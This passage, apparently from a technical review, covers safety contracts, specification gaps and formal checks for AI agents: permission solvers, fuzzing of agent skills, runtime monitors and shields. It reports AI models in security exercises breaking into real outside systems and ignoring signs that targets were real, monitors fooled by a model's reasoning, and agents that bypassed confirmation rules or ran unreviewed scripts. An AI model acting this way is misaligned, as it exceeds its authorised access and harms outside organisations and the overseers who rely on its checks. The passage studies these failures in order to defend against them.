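2. Both hold only when the samples are fresh and the reading is accurate, so G = F ∩ R.
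3. The combined assumption is F ∪ (F ∩ R)ᶜ, which includes every possible behaviour.

The combined system therefore guarantees fresh samples and an accurate reading with no assumptions, because the sensor supplies what the estimator needs. If the estimator is accurate only when the truck is level, and nobody wrote that assumption down, the calculation still gives the same result, but the gauge is wrong on every steep hill.

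The same theory also compares written contracts to determine when one component can safely replace another. The new contract must assume no more than the old one and guarantee at least as much.

### Strong and weak contracts

Sljivo, Jaradat and colleagues, in *Deriving Safety Contracts to Support Architecture Design of Safety Critical Systems*, use two kinds of contract for reusable components. A strong contract applies in every context, so its assumptions must always hold and the component must always provide its guarantee. A weak contract describes behaviour in a particular context, and its guarantee applies only when its own assumptions and all the strong contracts hold.

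Their example is an aircraft's wheel-braking system, which must issue a braking command within 10 milliseconds of receiving the pedal signals. A weak contract guarantees this for one platform and one compiler, the program that translates source code for the processor. It also assumes limits on four delays:

| Source of delay | Assumed limit |
|---|---|
| Hydraulics | 4 ms |
| Brake control unit | 4 ms |
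| Communication between them | 0.1 ms |
| Emergency mode | 1 ms |

These add up to 9.1 ms. If the manufacturer changes the processor, the assumptions no longer hold and someone has to repeat the timing analysis.

Sljivo and colleagues then add a simple timer. If neither the normal nor the alternate braking mode has produced a command after 9 ms, the timer activates the emergency brake within another 1 ms. The timer's strong contract lists no assumptions, and the strong contract for the whole braking system lists one, that the timer and the emergency brake are sufficiently independent of the modes they back up.

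This resembles run-time assurance. A simple component usually depends on fewer things than a complicated one, which makes its contract easier to reuse. The timer's contract lists no assumptions, but the timer presumably still needs electrical power and a clock that runs at the right speed.

### Why nobody can show that a contract is complete

Sljivo and colleagues argue that engineers can judge a contract's completeness only against a reference point, because nobody can capture every assumption. They use a fault tree, a diagram that starts with an unwanted event and branches into the faults that could cause it. For the event "the braking command is late", the contract guarantees that the command is not late, and its assumptions rule out the faults below that event in the tree. If the event requires two faults at once, the contract needs to rule out only one of them.

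An engineer checks the contract by confirming that its assumptions cover every fault in the relevant branch of the fault tree. This can expose an omission after a design change, as it did when the timer altered the tree. But the tree did not include the platform or the compiler, so the check would have passed without any assumptions about them. Sljivo and colleagues added those assumptions themselves.

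They cite the Ariane 5 rocket as a case where causal analysis missed an important assumption. Its engineers had reused software from the previous rocket that performed calculations just before lift-off. Restarting it might have taken time, so they left it running after lift-off. During the flight, its unneeded calculations caused an error that rebooted the processor.

Graydon and Bate give several further reasons why good safety contracts are hard to write:

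- Nobody can prove that a formal model does not oversimplify the world, and developers cannot reliably list everything their software depends on.
- Hazards depend on the whole system. A component that briefly stops the processor from responding to other signals may be harmless in one vehicle and dangerous in another.
- Much of the evidence applies only to one system. After recompiling a program for a new processor, developers have to rerun its tests even if they haven't changed the source code.
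- Confidence is difficult to measure. Dealing with three out of four known threats to a claim says little if there may be others that nobody has identified.

They conclude that developers cannot treat a component as safe merely because its stated assumptions hold. Each new system needs its own safety analysis, including a search for unstated assumptions that the system violates. Sljivo and colleagues likewise intend their method to make changes less risky, not to replace that analysis.

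### When one of the components is a planner

A planner makes this harder because it can change the conditions that other components depend on. Consider a warehouse robot whose safety case has three modules:

| Component | Assumption | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| People detector | The ceiling camera has a clear view | It reports anyone within 5 m of the robot |
| Speed controller | The detector reports anyone within 5 m | The robot stops before hitting anyone |
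| Planner | The map of free floor space is correct | It puts each pallet in a free space |

One day all the usual spaces are full, so the planner stacks pallets in an aisle and blocks the camera's view. The robot then hits someone behind the stack. The planner has met its contract, because the floor space was free. The detector has met its contract because its assumption was false, and so has the speed controller.

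Unlike the delivery robot, the planner gained nothing by making the assumption false. Synthesis methods that stop a controller from making its own assumptions false would not help here, because the assumption of a clear view appears only in the detector's contract.

Engineers could add the detector's assumption to the planner's guarantees, so that the planner must never obstruct the camera, and do the same with every other written assumption in the safety case. Like G ¬production_data_lost, these requirements cover unlisted actions, but the planner has to predict effects such as whether a stack of pallets will block the camera's view. The method also cannot protect unwritten assumptions.

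Engineers can often tell from a conventional component's connections which other components it might affect. A brake control unit, for example, sends commands to the hydraulics over a direct link. But a planner with a robot arm or a command shell can affect components that no diagram connects it to. Even strict partitioning between two programs may not isolate them from each other if an agent can write to a document that both read.

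Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) note in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* that traditional safety cases rely on well-specified boundaries, stable architectures and known failure modes. They also note that many applications use language models from other companies, which can update them outside the application owner's control. An update may change which actions a planner chooses without changing its written contract, so comparing the old and new contracts would not reveal the change.

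### A contract as uncertain deduction

Engineers are rarely certain that an assumption holds, so some researchers attach degrees of confidence to both halves of a contract. A simple version uses ordinary probability. Suppose the camera's view is clear with probability 0.9. The detector works with probability 0.99 when the view is clear and 0.5 when it is not. Overall, it works with probability:

P(G) = P(A) × P(G given A) + P(not A) × P(G given not A)

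= (0.9 × 0.99) + (0.1 × 0.5) = 0.891 + 0.05 = 0.941

The detector therefore fails with probability 0.059, and blocked views account for 0.05 of that. Improving its success rate in clear conditions from 0.99 to 0.999 would raise its overall success rate only to about 0.949. Keeping the view clear 99% of the time would raise the overall rate to about 0.985.

Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026), in *CUBICS*, use subjective logic, which also represents how much evidence lies behind a probability. An opinion about a true-or-false claim has a belief, a disbelief and an uncertainty, which add up to 1. It also has a base rate, the probability to use in the absence of evidence. In the version that Herd and Heinemann (2026), in *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments*, describe, r successes and s failures give:

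belief = r/(r + s + 2), disbelief = s/(r + s + 2), uncertainty = 2/(r + s + 2)

The expected probability is the belief plus the base rate times the uncertainty. With a base rate of 0.5, this gives:

| Evidence | Belief | Disbelief | Uncertainty | Expected probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 9 successes, 1 failure | 0.75 | 0.083 | 0.167 | 0.833 |
| 900 successes, 100 failures | 0.898 | 0.100 | 0.002 | 0.899 |

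A deduction operator then combines an opinion about the assumption with opinions about the guarantee in each case, much as the sum above combines probabilities. Engineers can see whether a weak conclusion comes from bad results or from a lack of evidence.

In *CUBICS*, the assumptions describe the component's situation. For example, two options each for rain, wind and time of day give eight situations, with a separate opinion for each about whether the component is safe. Herd and colleagues tested the method on simulated data and on a vision system that detects people and other objects in road scenes. They left contracts that span several components for future work, so the tests did not cover a case like the warehouse, where one component disrupts another.

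An unlisted assumption has no term in either calculation. The sum covers two cases, a clear view and a blocked one, which together include every possibility. Suppose the detector also needs people to wear high-visibility vests, as everyone did during testing. The estimate of 0.99 then applies only to people in vests. If 20% of the people in the warehouse are visitors without vests, and the detector works half the time for them whatever the view, the true probability is:

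(0.8 × 0.941) + (0.2 × 0.5) = 0.853

The engineers would still calculate 0.941. The formula is correct, and it would give 0.853 if its inputs came from tests with the right mix of people. But nobody has a reason to collect that evidence until someone suspects that vests matter. Similarly, *CUBICS* requires its situations to cover every possibility, and a visitor without a vest on a dry, calm day falls under the "dry, calm, day" situation.

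Engineers can add uncertainty to allow for assumptions they may have missed. Herd and Heinemann do this for a traffic-cone detector because they cannot be sure of the quality of its test data. They also reduce confidence when failures appear in operation. This is more cautious than treating the list of assumptions as complete, but engineers must judge how much uncertainty to add, and a lower confidence figure does not identify the missing assumption. Graydon and Bate repeat a warning that precise figures based on dubious data can be "superficially plausible nonsense".

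### The test network that was not sealed

An assumption can be written down and still be false. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, published by Anthropic in September 2026, describes four incidents in which its Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. The models were doing security exercises in which they had to find a hidden piece of information. Their instructions described the environment as a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the internet.

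Anthropic ran these exercises without the safeguards that accompany its released models, to measure what the models could do. Its first account of the incidents, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), says that this is safe only if the test is properly contained. In effect, Anthropic assumed that the test environments, which a partner company had built, were contained. The two companies misunderstood each other about internet access, and neither knew that the connection was open.

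The models' instructions stated this assumption as a fact, but nobody had checked it thoroughly enough. Separately, the instructions had a specification gap, because they did not say which systems were part of the exercise or limit where the models could search. An attack on an outside company could therefore appear to serve the written task.

In July, Anthropic considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. By September, it had concluded that the models tended to disregard or misread evidence that the internet was real, and were willing to take harmful actions to complete the task. One model stopped after recognising that its target was real, but it continued in most reruns. A planner may therefore judge poorly whether its assumptions still hold, especially when its instructions assert them.

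A monitor can inherit the same mistake. When Anthropic tested new monitors that read the models' reasoning, it found they would have missed one of the incidents because they accepted the model's reasoning that the environment was simulated. Sljivo and colleagues' timer has to be independent of the parts it backs up, and these monitors were not independent enough of the model. Anthropic's live blocking monitors caught the behaviour reliably, but the company still believes proper isolation from the internet would have prevented the incidents.

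### Contracts proposed for agents in 2026

Several recent proposals write contracts for agents built on language models. *Soteria* (2026) attaches a precondition and a postcondition to each tool. A tool that the agent makes at run time would need a new contract before this approach could cover it. *Alignment Contracts for Agentic Security Systems* (2026) offers a guarantee that holds even if the model is hostile, but explicitly assumes that the monitor can observe the agent's effects. *Agenra* (2026) describes a permission system and lists what is trusted without proof, including the behaviour of outside tools and the judgement of human reviewers. Such lists give a safety case assumptions to check, although they may be incomplete.

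Zabolotnii (2026), in *Trust Is Not a Score*, proposes a Runtime Assurance Contract, which decides whether an agent may take a consequential action. It has six parts:

- limits on what the agent may do alone, with review or not at all
- rules on which components may perform each task
- a policy for what happens next, such as retrying, asking a person or stopping
- a named human authority with enough time to review
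- a record of the evidence behind every decision
- a set of mandatory checks, called gates.

The agent may take a step only if the policy selects it and every applicable gate passes. An unknown result counts as a failure, and a good result elsewhere cannot compensate for it. For example, an agent preparing a medication order from an outdated list of the patient's medicines must refresh the list and then get approval from a qualified clinician. If no clinician can respond in time, the agent must wait or stop.

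This turns some assumptions into conditions that the system must check. If isolation from the internet had been a gate in Anthropic's exercises, an unverified connection would have stopped the test, but someone would still have had to think to include it.

Zabolotnii tested the gates on simulated changes to software. Half of the 174 cases contained a violation, such as an embedded password or an attempt to write outside the permitted folder. The comparison was a weighted sum of warning signals, which blocks an action when the total reaches a threshold. One version used the weights and threshold from a software vendor's published example, and another used the best settings that Zabolotnii could find afterwards. The table shows how many violations each method let through:

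| Method | First run, of 87 | After repairs to the detectors, of 87 | New cases, of 79 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum, published settings | 80 | 80 | 78 |
| Weighted sum, best settings | 7 | 0 | 35 |
| Gates | 7 | 0 | 35 |

The published weights were 0.45, 0.30 and 0.25 and the threshold was 0.6, so no single warning could block an action. Zabolotnii proves that, for yes-or-no warnings, the weighted sum gives the same decisions as the gates exactly when the threshold is no higher than the smallest weight, so that any one warning is enough to block an action.

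The results on the new cases are more important. An AI system from another company wrote these cases from the policy and a public description of the gates, without seeing the earlier cases. Some of the 35 misses came from the test setup or from things the detectors were not meant to catch. Excluding those, the gates missed 16 of 62 violations (26%). Seven of these misses involved credentials in forms that the detector did not recognise, and eight involved ways of silencing software tests. A gate can't respond to a violation that no detector reports, and a probability calculation has the same limitation when an assumption is left off the list.

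Zabolotnii also compared the full contract with a version that checks only the current gates and has no memory. On 18 hand-written sequences, the full contract made the expected decision every time, and the simpler version did so 12 times. For example, the full contract cancels an earlier approval if the action or its context changes. But in another simulation with 72 attempted actions, a separately written program with the same policy and memory did as well as the full contract. The studies do not show any benefit in real use, and the medical, industrial and judicial examples are only illustrations.

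Paduraru, Bouruc and Stefanescu (2026), in *A Trace-Based Assurance Framework for Agentic AI Orchestration*, propose contracts that a program checks against a record of the agent's messages and actions. Some apply to a single step and others to the whole trace or its beginning. Their templates include:

- **Verification:** a verification step must occur within the last h steps before any outside call with side effects.
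- **Least privilege:** an agent may call a service only with permission and with approved arguments.
- **Progress:** a measure of the remaining work must fall at least once in every window of w steps, unless the run ends.
- **Containment:** the system must detect a fault within a set number of steps and respond to it within another.

The framework would also search for small disturbances, such as a delayed reply or an ambiguous request, that make an agent break a contract. It would record each failure so developers could replay it. Paduraru and colleagues define these methods and the measures for evaluating them, but do not report an empirical study.

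The templates still leave specification gaps. As worded, the verification rule does not require the check to be about the action that follows. If h is 3, an agent could verify a customer's address, delete the account two steps later, and still satisfy the rule. The containment rule applies only to faults that a tester injects or the system observes. If a service returns plausible but outdated data during normal use and nobody notices, the rule's condition is false, so the trace satisfies the contract.

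## Finding gaps by analysis, testing and monitoring of assumptions

The first sign of a specification gap is often an accident. Engineers can look for gaps earlier, when they write the requirements, grant permissions or test the system, and they can keep looking while a plan is running. Each search covers only what someone has chosen to include in it.

### Checking the requirements

Formal verification needs a model of the system and a set of requirements to check it against. Rozier argued in *Specification* (2016) that specification is probably the biggest bottleneck in verifying autonomous systems. Her team spent more than 100 person-hours preparing the model and requirements for one design of an automated air traffic control system. They then used model checking, in which a program searches the model for behaviour that violates a requirement, and this took less than 10 hours. A follow-up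 study needed over 1,000 person-hours of preparation for 1,620 checks, which averaged about five minutes each, or roughly 135 hours of computing in total.

AI has since made the proofs much less work to produce. In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) describe how an Anthropic engineer had Claude Opus 5.5 formalise the code of a software kit for building agents. A couple of short prompts led to 16 proposed code changes that fixed bugs. Tolmach and Klaus, who write for a verification company, consider this an excellent way to find bugs, but they point out that people still have to choose what to prove.

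A satisfiability check can find some errors in a specification without a model of the system. It searches for a trace that makes a formula true. Rozier recommends running the check on each formula, on its negation and on all the formulas together. If no trace satisfies the formula, it contradicts itself. If no trace satisfies the negation, the formula allows every trace. If each formula is satisfiable but the whole set isn't, some of the requirements conflict.

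Suppose an author wants every backup in a storage service that runs indefinitely to be followed by another, and writes G(backup → F backup). This formula is true of every trace because F includes the present step, so each backup satisfies the requirement by itself. Checking the negation exposes the mistake, since no trace satisfies it. The author needed G(backup → X F backup), which requires another backup at a later step.

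A vacuity check looks for a part of a formula that makes no difference to whether the system satisfies it. For example, the rule G(refund → F confirm) requires a confirmation after each refund. The checker replaces "F confirm" with "false" and tests the result, G(refund → false), against the model. If that also holds, the original rule is true only because the model contains no refunds. The cause may be a naming error. If the grounding counts calls to "issue_refund" as refunds but the shop has renamed its tool "refund_order", the rule will always hold, even when the agent issues refunds without confirmation.

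This check would probably not have helped PocketOS. Its git rule held vacuously on 24 April, but a rule against destructive commands also holds vacuously on most days when nothing goes wrong. The rule would have passed the check in a model of everything the agent could do, because an agent with git can run a hard reset, which would trigger the rule.

Mutation instead looks for changes to the system that the requirements would fail to detect. An engineer alters the behaviour of a model or program and checks the requirements again. Suppose a storage agent must delete nothing before approval (¬delete W approve) and must log every deletion at the next step (G(delete → X log)). Normally it obtains approval to delete volume 1, deletes it and logs the deletion.

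| Change to the agent's behaviour | Approval rule | Logging rule |
|---|---|---|
| It skips the log entry | Holds | Fails |
| It deletes volume 1 before obtaining approval | Fails | Holds |
| It deletes and logs volume 2 instead | Holds | Holds |
| It deletes and logs volume 2 as well | Holds | Holds |
| It first copies volume 1 to a public address | Holds | Holds |

The last three changes survive, so each may reveal a gap. The third and fourth rows show that the approval rule doesn't connect an approval to a particular volume. An engineer has to decide whether each surviving change is unwanted, because some, such as different wording in the log, will be harmless.

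Mutation can also reveal that a requirement allows the car to sit still in the market square. G ¬collision is satisfiable, so is its negation, and a controller can meet it. But if an engineer changes the car so that it waits instead of driving, the requirement still holds, which suggests that the specification is incomplete.

Mutation generators use a fixed set of alterations, such as dropping, repeating or reordering steps and changing their arguments. These could produce the first four rows of the table but not the fifth, because copying a volume was not part of the original behaviour. Someone has to add that action to the model first, so mutation has trouble with the new types of action that planners introduce.

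### Searching a permission policy for forbidden requests

A permission policy specifies which requests a system will allow. OpenShell, NVIDIA's software for running agents in sandboxes, sends their network traffic through a supervisor that enforces a policy from outside the agent's workload. The supervisor can let an agent read through an API but not write through it. OpenShell's Policy Prover uses formal logic to verify what a policy permits. *What we have learned applying formal methods to control AI agents* (Watson, 2026) applies this kind of reasoning to changes in long-running agents' permissions.

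The input to such a tool is a policy and a description of what should be impossible. A solver then looks for a request that the policy allows and the description forbids. Suppose an agent may read anything through a cloud provider's API, but should write only to a project called "staging". The policy's author describes each request x by its method and path, and writes:

allowed(x) = read(x) ∨ (write(x) ∧ the path starts with "/projects/staging")

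The forbidden requests are writes to anything outside that project:

forbidden(x) = write(x) ∧ the path does not start with "/projects/staging/"

The query is whether any x satisfies allowed(x) ∧ forbidden(x). It can be worked through by hand:

1. Every forbidden request is a write, so the permission to read is irrelevant.
2. The path must therefore start with "/projects/staging" but not with "/projects/staging/".
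3. A path such as "/projects/staging-backups/volumes/7" meets both conditions, so the policy lets the agent delete a volume of backups.

The author left out a slash. With the slash added to the policy, the second step requires a path that both starts with "/projects/staging/" and doesn't, which is impossible, so the solver finds no such request. This result holds for every path, including paths in projects that don't exist yet.

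Testing the policy by hand would probably have missed the error, since a path in staging and a path in production both give the right answer. Google's *Securing the agentic era* (2026) makes a similar case for its policy-checking framework, which uses the Z3 solver. Unit tests may not cover all production inputs, and an AI agent that writes a policy may fit it too closely to the tests it has seen.

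The same technique can check a change to a policy. If "maximum" describes the most that an agent should ever be allowed to do, the solver searches for a request x that satisfies new(x) ∧ ¬maximum(x). Finding none shows that the new policy stays within the limit, however many small changes led to it. *Cedar as the policy language in OpenShell* (Raman, 2026) gives decidable comparison as one of NVIDIA's reasons for adopting Cedar, a policy language. Comparison is decidable if a program can always determine in finite time whether one policy permits something that another does not.

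The result depends on the vocabulary the engineer uses to describe requests. The query above treats "read" as harmless. If the provider has an old address that deletes a volume when it receives a read request, the solver will still report that the policy is safe. Some services also accept every operation at a single path, with the details in the body of the request, so a model that contains only methods and paths can't distinguish a deletion from a change of domain name. NVIDIA's supervisor can inspect some of these requests more closely, which enlarges the vocabulary, but the engineer still has to choose it.

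A query about single requests also misses harm that arises from a sequence. Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues (2026), in *Tether*, give a three-command example. The agent uploads a harmless status report to an outside site, copies a confidential inventory over it, and uploads the file again. The first and third commands are identical, so a policy that keeps no record of earlier steps must allow both or block both.

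Tether labels each file, and the label follows the data when it moves. After the copy, the report counts as sensitive and the second upload fails. Because Tether's policies are written in Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs, a policy author can prove statements about whole sequences of actions, such as that the agent never uses the network after reading a sensitive file. But the proof relies on labels that someone assigned. In the example, the inventory is marked as sensitive and every other file as public, so if there were a second confidential file that nobody had marked, the agent could upload it without violating the policy.

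### Testing skills with ordinary requests

Testing an agent on tasks shows what it actually does, not just what analysis of a policy shows it could do. In *No Attack Required*, Li, Wen and colleagues (2026) tested whether ordinary requests, with no attacker involved, could make an agent break a skill's own rules. Skills are folders of instructions, and sometimes scripts, that an agent loads for a particular kind of work. Many include safety rules in plain language, or guardrails, such as "always confirm with the user before locking or unlocking".

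They collected all 13,433 skills from the marketplace of OpenClaw, an open-source agent system, on 7 March 2026. They kept 402 that declared explicit safety rules, could modify something, handled sensitive resources and came with working code. Their tool, SEFZ, then tested each skill by semantic fuzzing, which means generating many requests automatically and varying their meaning. It works as follows:

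1. A language model reads each guardrail and picks out the guarded action and the check that must come before it. A fixed procedure converts these into a forbidden path. For "deletes require user confirmation", the path runs from the user's request to a deletion with no confirmation in between.
2. The model writes plausible requests and varies them. It might replace "delete" with "take care of", claim that there is an emergency, or answer a request for confirmation with "My wife already said yes."
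3. An agent carries out each request three times in a sandbox that simulates the side effects, while SEFZ records its actions and how they depend on one another.
4. A program searches the combined record for the forbidden path. It also gives partial credit for near misses, which guides the choice of later variations.

SEFZ found violations in 120 of the 402 skills, or 29.9%. In 26 deployed skills, the violations were previously unknown and relevant to security. On a sample of 50 skills, the full tool found violations in 17, while a version that used fixed templates to rephrase requests found them in only 8. A skill with no reported violation may therefore still have one that was missed by the search, which stopped after at most 50 rounds.

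Reading the rules more carefully would not have caught every problem. Li and colleagues had a separate language model rate the clarity of every guardrail, and in 46 of the 120 skills with violations, it rated all the guardrails as well written. One of these told the agent to inform the user before acting in a "critical" domain and wait for explicit approval, but did not define "critical" or "explicit approval". Judging whether clear writing reduces the risk would also require knowing how many of the 282 skills in which SEFZ found no violations had guardrails that were all rated as well written.

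Several of the failures involved unlisted actions. A smart-home skill required confirmation for the named commands "on", "off" and "toggle", but not for a general command, "call", which could control the same devices. When a user asked the agent to unlock the front door, the agent used "call" and the door opened without confirmation. The confirmation step for the named commands would have failed too, because its script waited for typed input that an agent cannot give and then treated the missing answer as consent.

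In another case, a document-management skill told the agent to publish with a particular command and a confirmation flag, but the command didn't exist. The agent instead sent a request directly to the service's API and published the document without confirmation. A security-audit skill referred to a script that its author had not included, so the agent wrote its own 6-kilobyte script and ran it without review.

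Some of these cases are plain violations of the written rule. The smart-home skill's rule covered every way of unlocking a door, but the code meant to enforce it had a gap. In other skills, the written rule itself was too narrow. One rule required confirmation for adding a server to a list but not for removing one or changing file permissions, and agents did both freely.

SEFZ has two sources of error. A language model labels the recorded events, so the search is only as reliable as those labels. The tool also merges the three runs of each request, which could produce a forbidden path that no single run contained. A more basic limit is that SEFZ derives most of its forbidden paths from written guardrails. It adds a few general paths for deletion, remote execution and credentials, which can reveal a missing rule about those actions. But if a skill can send embarrassing messages to a user's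 employer and no guardrail mentions it, SEFZ has no corresponding forbidden path to search for.

### Deleting a requirement on purpose

Researchers can measure whether a monitor detects missing requirements by removing known ones. Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026) did this in *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* with SpecGAP, one of three parts of a software-engineering benchmark. They took 100 programming tasks, each with a detailed document and a finished program, and deleted 484 conditions from the documents. They checked that the remaining text was coherent and didn't reveal the deleted conditions. In their example, a document no longer specifies how to score unanswered questions, a choice that can reverse the ranking of the models being tested.

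A monitor built on a language model receives the shortened document and the program, and must name the important behaviour that the document leaves unspecified. Its score, from 0 to 1, combines how many of the deleted conditions it finds with how many of its reports match a deleted condition. Two other language models decide which reports match.

| Monitor | With the original files | With organised evidence |
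|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 0.494 | 0.558 |
| GLM-5.3 | 0.481 | 0.526 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.456 | 0.505 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.328 | 0.331 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.123 | 0.218 |

The last column gives results with Sun and colleagues' method, which groups related pieces of code and shows the monitor how they connect. The method helped seven of the eight models tested, but even at the best score, many omissions go unnoticed or many reports match no deleted text. Some of those unmatched reports may be useful, because the original documents could have had gaps before anything was deleted.

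SpecGAP is easier than the real problem in one respect. The finished program still implements each deleted condition, so the monitor can find it by comparing the code with the document. If nobody thought of a requirement, the program may contain no trace of it. At PocketOS, for example, no code protected the production volume from the agent's token, so comparing the code with the document would not have revealed the gap.

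Another part of the benchmark, FeedbackTrace, comes closer to that situation. It uses 100 real sessions in which a user later objected to something a coding agent had decided, such as deleting saved data during a clean-up. The monitor receives only the record from before the objection and has to identify the decision that needed checking. The best score was 0.518. Longer records made the relevant evidence harder to find. Averaged across three of the models, the share of sessions in which a model pointed to at least one correct piece of evidence fell from 67% on the shortest records to 42% on the longest, and agents that work for days will produce much longer records.

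### Monitoring what a plan depends on

Once a plan is running, engineers can monitor the assumptions it relies on. The monitor needs a list of these assumptions and access to sensor readings or events, and it reports which assumption has failed. Under an assume-guarantee contract, a component must meet its guarantee only while its assumption holds, so the report also shows that a proof relying on that guarantee no longer applies.

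A classical planner's action model can provide some of the assumptions to monitor. If a delivery drone's "release parcel" action requires a clear delivery point, any plan that includes the action assumes that the point will be clear when the drone arrives. A monitor can check this during the flight, while the planner still has time to choose another destination. A planner built on a language model may not produce such conditions, and then a person or another program has to write them.

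Checking an assumption can give an earlier warning than checking the requirement. Suppose a drone must land with at least 10% of its charge left. It starts with 60% and flies 1 km out and 1 km back, and the plan assumes that it uses 2% per 100 m, or 40% in all. After 500 m, a headwind has made it use 15% instead of 10%. The requirement still holds, because 45% remains, but at 3% per 100 m the whole trip would use all 60%. A monitor that checks the rate of use can report the problem at 500 m, when turning back would bring the drone home with 30% even if the rate stayed the same. A monitor that checks only the remaining charge would not report it until the drone was about 1.7 km into its trip, 300 m short of home.

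Engineers have used formal monitors on real aircraft to detect unusual situations that they could not verify at design time. Rozier describes R2U2, which her group developed to turn formal specifications into monitors and combine their results with probabilistic reasoning about the system's health. This combination is useful because a strange reading can mean either that the world has changed or that a sensor has failed. The group applied R2U2 to two of NASA's uncrewed aircraft, Swift and DragonEye. Monitors written in Copilot have flown on an Edge 540 aircraft and covered, among other things, the pitot tubes that measure airspeed.

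A monitor can reveal a failed assumption that nobody wrote down by comparing predictions with observations. Before each action, the planner's model predicts the next value of every variable it tracks, and the monitor reports any observed value that differs from the prediction by more than a set tolerance. If a drone climbs more slowly than predicted by more than the tolerance, the monitor reports the difference whether the cause is ice, a damaged propeller or extra weight. The tolerance must be large enough to avoid frequent false alarms but small enough to detect slow changes.

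Such a monitor could also have exposed the faulty action model that predicted no effect from api_delete(v), because the provider's list of volumes would have been one shorter than predicted after the call. The warning would have come too late to save that volume, but it could have stopped the agent from deleting another. The monitor would also have missed effects on anything it didn't track. Its observations must come from a source other than the planner, or it could inherit the planner's mistakes, as Anthropic's test monitors did.

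### What surprise-free runs show

Suppose developers have used all these methods and then run the system 3,000 times without a surprise, meaning any unwanted behaviour that their specification accepts. If each run has the same probability p of a surprise and the runs are independent, the chance of 3,000 clean runs is (1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which this chance falls to 5%:

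(1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰ = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/3000) ≈ 0.001

The developers can therefore rule out, at the usual 95% confidence level, a surprise rate much above 0.1% per run. A service that handles 100,000 tasks a month could still have 100 surprises a month at that rate. For a large number n of clean runs, the bound is close to 3/n, so showing that the rate is below one in a million would take about three million clean runs.

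The runs also have to be independent. If the developers ran 30 tasks 100 times each, and the agent behaves almost the same way each time it sees a given task, they have closer to 30 independent runs than 3,000, and the bound rises to about 9.5%. The developers must also be able to recognise a surprise. If their checks detect only half of the surprises, the bound on the true rate for 3,000 independent runs doubles to about 0.2%, and SpecGAP's scores suggest that automated monitors may well miss that many. Fuzzing rounds that find no surprises can't be used in this calculation, because a fuzzer chooses requests to cause trouble, and these don't represent normal use.

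A change in the mix of tasks invalidates the bound even if the system stays the same. Suppose surprises occur in 1% of tasks that involve deletion and never in others. If only 30 of the 3,000 test runs involved deletion, the developers had a 74% chance of seeing no surprises. Customers then start using the agent mainly to clean up old files, and deletions rise to 40% of tasks. The overall rate of surprises becomes 0.4%, four times the bound. The 30 clean deletion runs supported only a weak bound of 9.5% on the rate for deletion tasks.

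Changing the planner also invalidates the bound, because p depends on which actions the planner chooses. An updated language model may complete the same tasks through different sequences of actions, some of which may reach gaps that the old model never reached. The earlier runs are relevant only as far as the developers can show that the two planners behave alike, which usually means running the tests again. Adding a tool also invalidates the bound, since none of the 3,000 runs could have used it.

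## Enforcing formal rules on language-model planners

Test results lose much of their value when the planner changes, but a check on each action can stay in place because it applies to whatever the planner proposes. Some checks limit the planner to a small set of encoded actions. Others inspect each tool call, or the effects of a command on files and network connections. Where a check is placed determines which facts it can use, and therefore what its guarantee covers.

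### A robot with 131,072 actions

Some of the earlier work concerned robots. Xiao and colleagues describe Safety Chip, a 2024 system that compiles temporal-logic rules into a filter that masks a robot agent's unsafe actions. *SafeTap* (Rodríguez and Sánchez, 2026) applies a similar idea to a simulated four-legged robot that takes commands in ordinary language.

When someone gives a command such as "move slowly", a language model translates it into 17 bits. Eight of them describe which feet touch the ground now and which will touch it next. The others set the gait, speed and turning direction, and whether the robot crouches or jumps. Another 20 bits hold sensor readings, including the type of terrain, the slope, the distance to an obstacle and the battery level. A shield, which is a runtime monitor that can replace an unsafe action instead of only blocking it, then applies rules such as:

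G(terrain = slippery → speed ≤ 3)

If the model selects speed 5 on slippery ground, the shield replaces that action with one that satisfies the rules before the robot executes it.

Rodríguez and Sánchez built the shield by synthesis, so the robot obeys the rules whatever the language model outputs, provided the sensor readings stay within stated bounds. They chose a 17-bit interface because its actions are discrete and interpretable and a synthesis tool can work with them. The interface allows only 131,072 actions, and the planner cannot produce any others, but it can still combine them in ways nobody foresaw. The shield stores enough history to enforce some rules about sequences, such as forcing a stop when the robot keeps slipping.

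This guarantee depends on the formulas, the sensor encoding and the assumptions about the environment. One of the paper's example assumptions limits how much the slope can change from one step to the next, and a kerb might violate it. The encoding has only four types of terrain, so wet rock has to count as either "rocky" or "slippery". It records how near an obstacle is but not what it is, so no rule over its 37 bits can make the robot keep further away from a child than from a chair.

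### Checking a call while the model writes it

Most software agents lack such a compact interface. They act through tool calls whose arguments can be any text or number, so a checker has to work with the tool's name, the arguments and the record of earlier calls.

*Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* describes Agent-C, which checks tool calls while the model is generating text. A developer writes rules about what must happen before or after a given call. Each time the model completes a call, Agent-C adds it to the trace of calls so far, translates the trace and the rules into a logical formula, and uses a solver to check whether they are compatible. If they aren't, Agent-C discards the call and the model tries again. With an open-weight model, Agent-C can discard only the faulty part of the generated text. Commercial providers don't expose the probabilities this requires, so with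 their models Agent-C has to request a new answer.

The rules can also use facts from a database. In a retail benchmark, the shop's policy requires refunds to go to the original payment method or an existing gift card. A customer who had paid by credit card asked for a refund to PayPal. Claude Sonnet 4.5 tried to issue it, although its instructions included the policy. With Agent-C, the agent refused and passed the case to a human. The check relied on a function, supplied by the tools' developers, that looks up how the customer paid for an order.

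Agent-C reached 100% conformance in every reported test, because it never executes a call that the solver rejects. That figure covers only the written rules, and the paper's own refund rule is looser than the shop's policy:

payment_method_same(order, payment) ∨ contains(payment, "gift_card")

The second half accepts any payment method with "gift_card" in its name, so it would allow a refund to another customer's gift card unless the refund tool itself blocked it. The paper's rule about looking up orders is too strict. The policy lets customers identify themselves by email or by name and postcode, but the printed rule accepts only email.

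The 100% figure also leaves out some things that no rule about calls can enforce. Agent-C does not check what the agent writes to the customer. If a rule requires a later call and the model ends the session without making it, Agent-C can only end the run with an error.

### Advice and verified plans

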